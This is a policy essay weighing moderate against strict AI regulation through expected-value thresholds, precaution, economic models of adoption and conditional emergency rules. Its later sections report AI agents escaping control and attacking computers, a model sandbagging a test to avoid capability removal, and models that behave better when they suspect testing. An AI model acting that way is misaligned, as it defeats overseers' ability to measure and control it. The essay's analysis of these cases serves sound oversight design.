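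Legislators often propose drastic measures after a shock. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later narrowed it to cover only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. In 2026, House members proposed a kill switch for AI after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government might regulate too harshly once it realised how much was about to change, or so incompetently that it harmed the industry without helping the public. If powerful AI is near, such a shock may come sooner and leave less time to prepare.

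The reply has limits. Three Mile Island was a licensed plant in a heavily regulated industry, so strict rules do not always prevent accidents. If Koomey and Hultman are right, the backlash also did less damage to nuclear power than people usually suppose. The prospect of a backlash supports only rules that make a disaster less likely or the response to it more sensible.

The fifth premise is easiest to defend for a short delay that applies to a few very large developers and ends unless a legislature renews it, and hardest to defend for permanent nonproliferation, which would restrict other people's freedom more each year. For policies in between, much depends on whether lawmakers write the rules before or after an emergency. American regulators changed the requirements for nuclear plants during construction, and some utilities had to tear out and replace what they had just built. An AI law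 that stated in advance what officials could do after a serious incident, and for how long, would let companies plan for it.

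## Deciding without knowing how fast AI will advance

Legislators have to choose between moderate and strict rules without knowing how fast AI will advance. Delaying the decision amounts to choosing the moderate rules, because they stay in force in the meantime. Legislators therefore need a way to compare the two kinds of rules without first settling on a forecast.

### When strict rules are worth their cost

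A simple comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that powerful AI comes soon.
- *L* is the loss to expect under moderate rules if it does.
- *e* is the share of that loss that strict rules would avert.
- *C* is the cost of strict rules, which society pays whether or not powerful AI comes soon.

Strict rules avert a loss of *e* × *L*, but only if powerful AI comes soon, so on average they avert *p* × *e* × *L*. They are worth having if this is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

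All five premises of the argument for radical regulation matter here. The claim that powerful AI may come soon is about *p*, and the claim that radical measures would work is about *e*. *L* depends on how dangerous such AI would be and on whether governments could tighten moderate rules in time. But each claim is now a matter of degree, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 2, in arbitrary units. The table shows how likely powerful AI would have to be for strict rules to be worth adopting.

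| Share of the loss that strict rules avert (*e*) | Lowest *p* at which they pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 30% | about 7% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| Less than 2% | None |
| Below zero (the rules backfire) | None |

Someone who puts the chance of powerful AI at 10% should support the rules if they would avert 30% of the loss, while someone who puts it at 35% should oppose them if they would avert only 5%. Dean Ball's position is roughly the second, since he thinks superintelligence is likely but doubts that a licensing system would help.

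Because *p* and *e* are multiplied, making a law twice as effective strengthens the case for it as much as doubling the chance that powerful AI comes soon. Most public argument is about *p*, although legislators can do more about *e*, for example by paying for good evaluators. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Kapoor and Narayanan, AI as Normal Technology, 2024) made the related point that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a single "probability of doom".

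The effectiveness of a pause depends on how much time it gains. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that alignment research needs anything from 0 to 20 more years, with every length equally likely, and that finishing it in time would avert the whole loss. An American pause that gained six months would then avert about 2.5% of the loss, and would pay only if *p* were above 80%. A treaty that gained five years would avert about 25%, which lowers the threshold to 8%. But a treaty would also cost more, and if it cost 10 instead of 2 the threshold would be 40%. (Six months could be worth much more against hacking.)

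Strict rules can also backfire, for instance if they hold back careful companies while careless ones catch up. In that case, the more likely powerful AI is, the more damage the rules do. Legislators who are unsure whether a law would help or backfire can weight each outcome by its probability. If a law has a 60% chance of averting 30% of the loss and a 40% chance of adding 30% to it, the law averts 6% on average and is worth passing if *p* is above about 33%.

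Strict rules may also cause a larger loss if powerful AI is near, because they might delay important cures. Suppose they cause a loss of 10 in that case and 2 otherwise. With *e* at 30%, the threshold rises only from 7% to 9%. With *e* at 5%, the rules are never worth adopting, because even if powerful AI is near, which is the case they are meant for, they cause a loss of 10 to avert a loss of 5.

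"Soon" can mean next year or eight years from now, and a law may work much better in one case than in the other. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within two years, when a new regulator could avert only 5% of the resulting loss, and a 30% chance that it arrives some years later, when an experienced regulator could avert 30%. If the loss is the same size in both cases, the expected benefit is 1% of that loss from the early case and 9% from the later one. Nine-tenths of the benefit therefore comes from the longer timeline, although people often defend strict rules by pointing to the shortest ones.

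Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes the same distinction between how likely a timeline is and how much an effort could achieve on it. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because power is more likely to become extremely concentrated on the shorter timeline. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought had researchers and donors in mind, and thinks that researchers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction. A regulator that takes two years to set up probably could not.

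### The precautionary principle

Under the inequality, a 1% chance of losing 100 is no worse than a certain loss of 1. Many people think governments should be more careful when the harm could be irreversible. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy and has a strong and a moderate form.

In the strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close by placing the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. A licensing law for AI does the same. Kapoor and Narayanan would reverse the burden, arguing in AI as Normal Technology that anyone who wants the state to restrict people's freedom has to justify the risk estimates behind the restriction.

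The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a government could not apply the strong form of the precautionary principle consistently. Strict rules can do serious harm too, as nuclear rules did when they led utilities to burn coal instead of building reactors, and nobody can prove in advance that a particular rule won't. A government that demanded proof of safety for everything could neither permit AI nor restrict it.

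Under the moderate form, governments weigh costs and benefits. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For AI, this means legislators may not treat *p* as zero just because experts disagree about it, but they still have to consider *C*. A more cautious government could also give irreversible losses extra weight. Tripling their weight would lower the 7% threshold in the example to about 2%. This is a reasonable way to be careful, although no calculation can show that three is the right number.

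### Maximin, and extreme harms on both sides

People who do not trust any estimate of *p* can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives the total losses in the example, with an extra row for rules that backfire by adding 10% to the loss.

| Choice | Loss if powerful AI comes soon | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rules | 100 | 0 |
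| Strict rules that avert 30% | 72 | 2 |
| Strict rules that backfire | 112 | 2 |

If strict rules avert 30% of the loss, the worst possible loss is 72 with them and 100 under moderate rules, so someone using maximin would choose strict rules even if *p* were one in a billion. At a *p* of 1%, the expected loss is 1 under moderate rules and 2.7 under strict ones, which is a large increase to accept for protection against an unlikely event.

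John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, thought it was suitable only in unusual situations, where people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about doing better than the safest option guarantees, and risk intolerable outcomes under the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a limited precautionary principle, and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. AI may meet some of these conditions, but choosing the safest option could mean giving up benefits people clearly care about, such as cures for common diseases.

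Maximin also doesn't settle the choice when every option could end in catastrophe, because anyone who compares only worst cases can defend either side by describing a bad enough outcome for the other. Uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, but bombing a data centre to enforce a treaty could start a nuclear war, and an office that controlled all powerful AI could help a government stay in power forever. A world without advanced AI might also fail to stop an engineered pandemic.

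Multiplying by probabilities does not remove this problem if the stakes are large enough. If *L* is 100,000 instead of 100, and *e* is 30%, strict rules are worth adopting whenever *p* is above 0.007%. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is enough reason to believe in him, because the reward would be infinite. They note that some people count all the humans who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile.

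But the same multiplication applies to catastrophes that strict rules might cause. When the stakes are that high on both sides, ordinary costs such as slower growth hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether the rules would raise or lower the total chance of catastrophe. That is again a question about effectiveness, which a larger *L* does not help to answer.

### The dispute over probabilities

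Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can when they use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to work out the frequency of large ones. The third is to offer a personal judgment and point to a good record on other questions, which works well for geopolitical events. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no reliable theory to calculate from, so every estimate of it is a personal judgment.

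These judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, though a quarter of them put it at 0.25% or lower and a quarter at 12% or higher. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

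A good forecasting record does not show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Extinction is too unlike the events on which forecasters have proved their skill, and ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

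In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements soon settled the question. They consider nuclear war different, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, which more observation would not change. They do not call all of AI's dangers speculative, and they accept that the risk of biological weapons is real.

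The AI Futures Project rejected this distinction, replying that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten in their estimates of a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Learning unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change those estimates, just as research on AI could change estimates of misalignment. The project added that some harms Kapoor and Narayanan take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, also lack precise models.

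Its other example is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from how quickly it was spreading, while "base-raters" pointed out that very bad scenarios rarely happen. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. It acknowledges that some scares prove unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but objects to treating a very uncertain danger as if it certainly did not exist.

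Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the numbers are too unreliable to use directly, because a legislator could justify almost any policy by choosing which expert's estimate to use. Suppose *L* is 100 at the AI experts' median estimate of 3% and changes in proportion to the estimate. With *e* at 30%, strict rules would be justified whenever *p* was above about 2% at the experts' upper figure of 12%, but *p* would have to be 80% at their lower figure of 0.25%.

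The AI Futures Project is right that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree, but the degree matters. The quartiles for nuclear war differ by a factor of 2.5, while the AI experts' quartiles for extinction differ by a factor of 48. The comparison with Covid-19 also works much better for estimating *p* than for estimating how often very capable AI would turn on people. Growthers had counts of real cases to extrapolate from. The nearest equivalent in AI is the record of growing capabilities, which is evidence about *p*. Kapoor and Narayanan accept forecasts of capability milestones, and recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. No similar series of data exists for the second estimate.

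However, poor evidence about a danger does not show that the danger is small. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote in AI as Normal Technology that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that anyone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. The objection is sound. Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that advocates of restrictions prove their case rests on a view about freedom and legitimate government, which people may share or reject whatever the risk of extinction is.

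Misalignment has also become less speculative by their own definition. After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers in the summer of 2026, nobody can reasonably say that the risk of serious unauthorised action by AI might be zero, although the risk of extinction still might be.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of their proposals meet this standard, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they also advise governments to promote open models, cautiously and for now, although they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course, but governments cannot recall a model's weights after they are published. By the essay's own standard,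 promoting open models is much less robust than the other proposals.

Legislators can still use the inequality without trusting anyone's exact figures, by asking what they would have to believe for a law to be worthwhile and whether those beliefs are reasonable. The evidence of fast progress in 2026 is probably enough to support a law that is worthwhile only if *p* is above 7%, but no present forecast is reliable enough to support one that requires 80%.

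### Slower adoption of a faster technology

Economists have modelled the closely related choice of how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should often adopt such a technology more slowly if it improves faster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of having a disastrous flaw. If the flaw exists, it comes to light after 20 years on average. By then, half of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage for as long as they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since removing chatbots from them may be impossible even if it becomes clear that students are learning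 less.

As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen. With these numbers, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

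The reason is that damage grows with the technology's abilities. At an interest rate of *ρ*, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *g* forever has a present value of 1/(*ρ* − *g*). With *ρ* at 4%, this is about 71 if *g* is 2.6% and 500 if *g* is 3.8%. A sector that waits a few years loses only the extra output of those years, whereas one that switches too early may be stuck with damage that grows indefinitely. The planner in the model is cautious only because a mistake might be permanent, not because it is especially averse to risk. The later version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), specifies that this result holds only if the damage is large.

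Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know a lot to set it. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date is simpler and also improves on leaving companies alone.

This model is the best formal support for the idea that faster progress calls for stricter rules, but it covers only part of the argument. Its rules restrict where people use a technology, and it leaves out the possibility that a laboratory loses control of an unreleased system. The model also works only if the technology improves at a rate below the interest rate, set here at 4% a year. People who expect powerful AI soon have far faster improvement in mind.

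The result depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024) considers what happens if people learn mainly by using the technology, and finds that society should then usually adopt it faster, particularly if society can still reverse course, so that problems appear sooner. Both assumptions are partly true of AI. Researchers discovered what Claude Mythos Preview could do before its general release, but people learned what a swarm of agents might do only after a real attack. Learning by use makes most sense for a closed model that its developer can withdraw, and least for one with published weights.

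### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the danger of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, society can use AI to grow faster, but each year of use carries a small chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to continue before stopping for good and keeping the wealth gained so far.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and that people now value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk).

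How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The growth rate and the danger are the same in every row. In the first row, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth, and in the last they should stop after less than two and a half years. Two people with the same expectations about AI could therefore disagree about regulation because one cares more about becoming very rich.

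If AI saves lives as well as creating wealth, the total risk worth accepting is much higher, as Nick Bostrom notes in a summary of Jones's work. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way as extra consumption, so even people who care little about becoming richer may accept a serious risk to gain them.

### Delay and the people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

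His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

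In Bostrom's later models, researchers can make AI safer during a delay. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and pointless if it is very slow. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, the length of the pause depends on the results of repeated tests of the system.

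A government that followed this advice would regulate deployment more strictly than development. It would want the power to block a release, and perhaps to limit internal use, but not a cap that slowed the work leading up to AGI. Restricting deployment without slowing development might be hard in practice, because companies that had raced to AGI would be under great pressure to deploy it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

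Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They give everyone the same constant 2.5% risk of dying each year, but about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is 20%. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting a year saves lives on balance only if it lowers that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. At the actual death rate, a reduction of about 0.6 points is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, people alive today would gain from the delay, even without counting future generations.

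Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. If extinction also means losing everyone who might have lived later, a small reduction in risk can justify even a very long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left this perspective out because of length and that it would matter to an overall judgment. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Acceleration is a fair description of the paper's advice for the years before AGI, but the paper also advises a pause afterwards.

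Another treatment for ageing would also change the result. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

| Model | Best policy | Assumption that matters most | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt gradually, and often more slowly if the technology improves faster | Damage grows with ability and may be permanent | Learning about dangers mainly through use |
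| Jones | Use AI for growth for a limited time, from about 2 to 40 years in the example | How quickly extra wealth loses its value | AI that also saves lives |
| Bostrom | Reach AGI quickly, then usually pause briefly | Only people alive now count, and AI could greatly extend their lives | Counting future generations, or another cure for ageing |

These models also assume a planner who can make everyone obey, which no government can do. If the United States stopped using AI for growth at the optimal time in Jones's model, a Chinese company might carry on and expose everyone to the same risk a few months later. The models are therefore a better guide to what the United States and China should want from a joint agreement than to what either should enact alone.

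## Rules that tighten only when danger appears

A legislature that can't tell how fast AI will advance may prefer to keep moderate rules for now and tighten them once the danger is clear. That works only if somebody notices the danger early enough and the government can then act. Some proposals focus on preparing the government to act. Others would write the stricter rules into law in advance, to take effect only if a specified event occurs.

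### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their plan for preparing "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up their ability to regulate well later. The plan rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
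- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Supporters of this approach would hold off on strict rules because there is still uncertainty about the technology, but since institutions are slow, they want to start preparing immediately.

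Many of Winter and Bullock's measures would give officials better information. Developers would publish what they can without revealing trade secrets and send sensitive details to a federal office, and auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves catastrophic risks, and most other protections apply only when a company has broken a law. Releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone would probably be legal.

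The government would also need people who can interpret the information. Winter and Bullock propose giving CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money (Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times CAISI's funding), subsidising independent evaluators, and perhaps creating a reserve of industry experts that officials could call on in an emergency.

Finally, they want laws that are easy to update. An agency can revise its definition of a frontier model much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Existing laws and bills allow this only in part. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53 every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), but the legislature still has to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

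The plan is "radical" only in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth paying for. Weighing a small chance of success against such high stakes could also justify almost any strict rule, but they reject strict rules because those can backfire, whereas wasted money rarely makes anyone less safe. They accept that a more capable government might be tempted to regulate too much, and they rely on elected officials to restrain it.

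Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as an example. But without those powers, a well-prepared agency that discovered an urgent danger might still have to ask Congress for the power to act. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, a number Winter and Bullock use to argue against overriding state laws too early. It's also a reason to doubt that Congress would respond to a warning in time.

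### The parts of a conditional rule

Conditional rules would fill this gap, since Congress would have passed them before the warning came. Such a rule has a trigger, a way to tell whether the trigger has occurred, a response, and somebody with the authority to decide.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if an independent assessor finds a present or impending catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend or restrict the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

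Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* that the trigger for such a rule will be either too vague or too specific. If an expert panel decides when the rule applies, companies can't plan for it. If the trigger is a test score, a developer can train its model to avoid crossing the threshold, or have it "sandbag", which means deliberately doing worse than it could.

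### A threshold for biological weapons

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that doubles a novice's odds of completing the laboratory steps towards making a virus. Applying this precise-sounding threshold would require somebody to measure how much a model raises those odds.

The most direct method is a randomised trial like the one with 153 novices. That trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the bar applied only when a trial of that size found a statistically significant effect, it would miss nearly two-thirds of the models that had just reached the threshold. Because so few novices succeed unaided, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Recruiting them, running the sessions and analysing the results would also take months.

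A written test is much quicker, but it doesn't measure whether a model helps people do laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 already outperformed most virologists on written questions in early 2025, so a trigger based on written answers would probably have applied by then, before there was good evidence that models helped anyone in a laboratory. A trigger based on the trial might not have restricted models until well after they began helping.

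The law could use both the written test and the trial, so that a high written score triggers a trial and the company can't sell the model until the results arrive. The effect of the law then depends on who has the burden of proof when the results are inconclusive, as they usually will be. Many dangerous models will go on sale if officials have to prove that a model is dangerous. If the company has to prove that its model is safe, every model that is good at biology will need approval, which turns the conditional rule into a licensing system for nearly all frontier models.

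The response also has to differ between closed and open-weight models. A company could sell a closed model with a classifier that blocks dangerous questions, and withdraw the model if the classifier failed. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so the bar has to come before publication. The law should also state when the bar ends. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". A company could argue that this excludes anything a downloadable model already provides. Since open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, the grounds for an order might disappear before anyone had improved the defences.

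### Emergency orders and expiry dates

An emergency power can cover dangers that the drafters of a threshold didn't think of, because it relies on an official's judgment. An opinion article on ArcaMax complained that California makes companies report AI catastrophes but gives no government body the power to respond. It called for authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

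California may soon create a rule of this kind. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither these recommendations nor the outline of the SAFE AI Act makes clear what evidence would count as an emergency. It adds that companies should rehearse a shutdown, because an order is useless if nobody knows how to carry it out or what else would stop working.

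The FRONTIER Act has the most developed safeguards against abuse. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order would have to include its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Congress would receive every order.

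The orders also expire. A sunset clause applies the same idea to a whole law or power, which ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. How much this restrains a government depends on who renews it. A declared national emergency in the United States lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Congress extended a surveillance power from the Patriot Act several times but let it lapse in 2020. The FRONTIER Act requires a fresh finding at each renewal, which is stronger than the rule for national emergencies but weaker than requiring a vote.

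Amodei's June 2026 essay proposed a looser kind of escalation. It would hold off on rules stricter than testing and a blocking power until AI resembled "weaponizable nuclear materials", meaning a threat to humanity as a whole. He reasoned that nobody could yet design the stricter rules well, just as nobody could have designed good testing rules in 2024.

But an inspector cannot measure a resemblance to nuclear material. Within three months Amodei himself was asking for slower development. If his June essay had been a statute, an official would have had to decide that summer whether its condition had been met, with no agreed test and with companies that stood to lose billions arguing that it hadn't.

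### When waiting is worth it

The earlier inequality can be extended to cover waiting. As before, strict rules cost 2 (*C*) and avert 30% (*e*) of a loss of 100 (*L*) if powerful AI comes soon, which has a 20% chance (*p*) of happening. Acting now therefore averts a loss of 6 on average, for a net benefit of 4.

Let *q* be the chance that, if powerful AI is coming soon, a clear warning arrives early enough for strict rules to have their full effect. A government that waits for the warning incurs *C* only if the warning comes, so waiting is worth *p* × *q* × (*e* × *L* − *C*), which is 0.2 × *q* × 28, or 5.6*q*. This is more than 4 only if *q* is above about 0.71.

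| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.6*q* | 0.71 |
| Powerful AI is likelier (*p* = 50%) | 13 | 14*q* | 0.93 |
| Strict rules cost more (*C* = 5) | 1 | 5*q* | 0.20 |
| Evidence makes the later rules better (*e* = 40%) | 4 | 7.6*q* | 0.53 |
| A late start makes them weaker (*e* = 20%) | 4 | 3.6*q* | Never |

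People who think powerful AI is likely should be much less willing to wait, as the argument for radical regulation predicts. But a burdensome measure, such as a moratorium, may be worth postponing even if the warning has only a modest chance of coming in time. Lighter measures are better adopted straight away. Winter and Bullock expect evidence to improve the later rules, while their critics expect delay to weaken them, and the last two rows show how much the case for waiting depends on who is right.

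False alarms make waiting slightly less attractive. If there were also a 25% chance of a false warning when no powerful AI was coming, the average loss from waiting would rise by another 0.4, and *q* would have to be above about 0.79 for waiting to be the better choice.

For a warning to be useful, it has to appear, people have to recognise it, and the government has to act on it. If those steps are independent, each has to succeed about 90% of the time for *q* to reach 0.71. Preparation can make the last two steps more likely to succeed. With *q* at 0.6, waiting is worth about 3.4, so the government should act now. If better evaluators and reporting cost 0.2 and raised *q* to 0.8, waiting would be worth about 4.3 and become the better choice.

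### What companies did at their own thresholds

AI companies have followed conditional rules of their own since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such policies name dangerous abilities and list the safeguards the company will adopt once a model has those abilities.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, which covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Two months later OpenAI also released ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, with stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, which is better than Leicht's worry about gaming would suggest. The thresholds did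 not keep either product off the market.

Companies have also changed their safety rules as their models came close to triggering them. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that stopping would do little good while competitors carried on. A company can't rewrite a statute on its own, but it can make the same argument to legislators.

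Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of hacking, a danger for which the 2025 versions of its policy had no formal threshold, so the restriction does not fit the threshold model. A commentary from CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggested that this decision could become a norm, with companies sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders during the six months or so before open models catch up. Such a norm would depend on companies judging dangers well when nobody had written them down, and agreeing on who counts as a defender.

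Even the company itself can be slow to recognize that a threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic may have been, by four months, with its threshold for AI-accelerated research. These cases suggest that company thresholds are fairly good at producing extra safeguards, but they offer little evidence that a threshold would stop a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

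A trigger that depends on a test works only if the model does its best on the test. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its mathematical ability. The model deliberately gave wrong answers. A conditional rule creates the same situation, because a high score leads to a restriction.

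Evaluators can partly correct for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide what they could do and found in 2024 that a little further training on good examples usually brought the ability back. But evaluators can do this training only with access to the model's weights or the company's training tools. A law that only lets evaluators send questions to a finished product would leave them unable to check for sandbagging.

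Tests of behaviour are harder to fix. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A model may therefore do well on a test because it is safe, or only because it recognised the test. Lawmakers could instead tighten rules after real incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Such incidents are much harder to misread, but some of the harm has happened by the time the rules tighten.

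### What the warnings of 2026 produced

Mythos Preview in April and the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer were about as clear as warnings are likely to be, and politicians noticed them quickly. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal bill, and Trahan wrote that the news about Mythos Preview had persuaded her, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Their draft came out in June. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, House members introduced both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, justifiably describes this speed as surprising.

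Binding law has been slower and milder. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in the weeks before the federal draft. The Bureau of AI mentions two bills that California's governor signed recently, one creating independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. All three are useful but incremental. Eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, neither Congress nor any state had given officials a new power to block a frontier model. The European Commission can restrict one, but under a law that predates both warnings.

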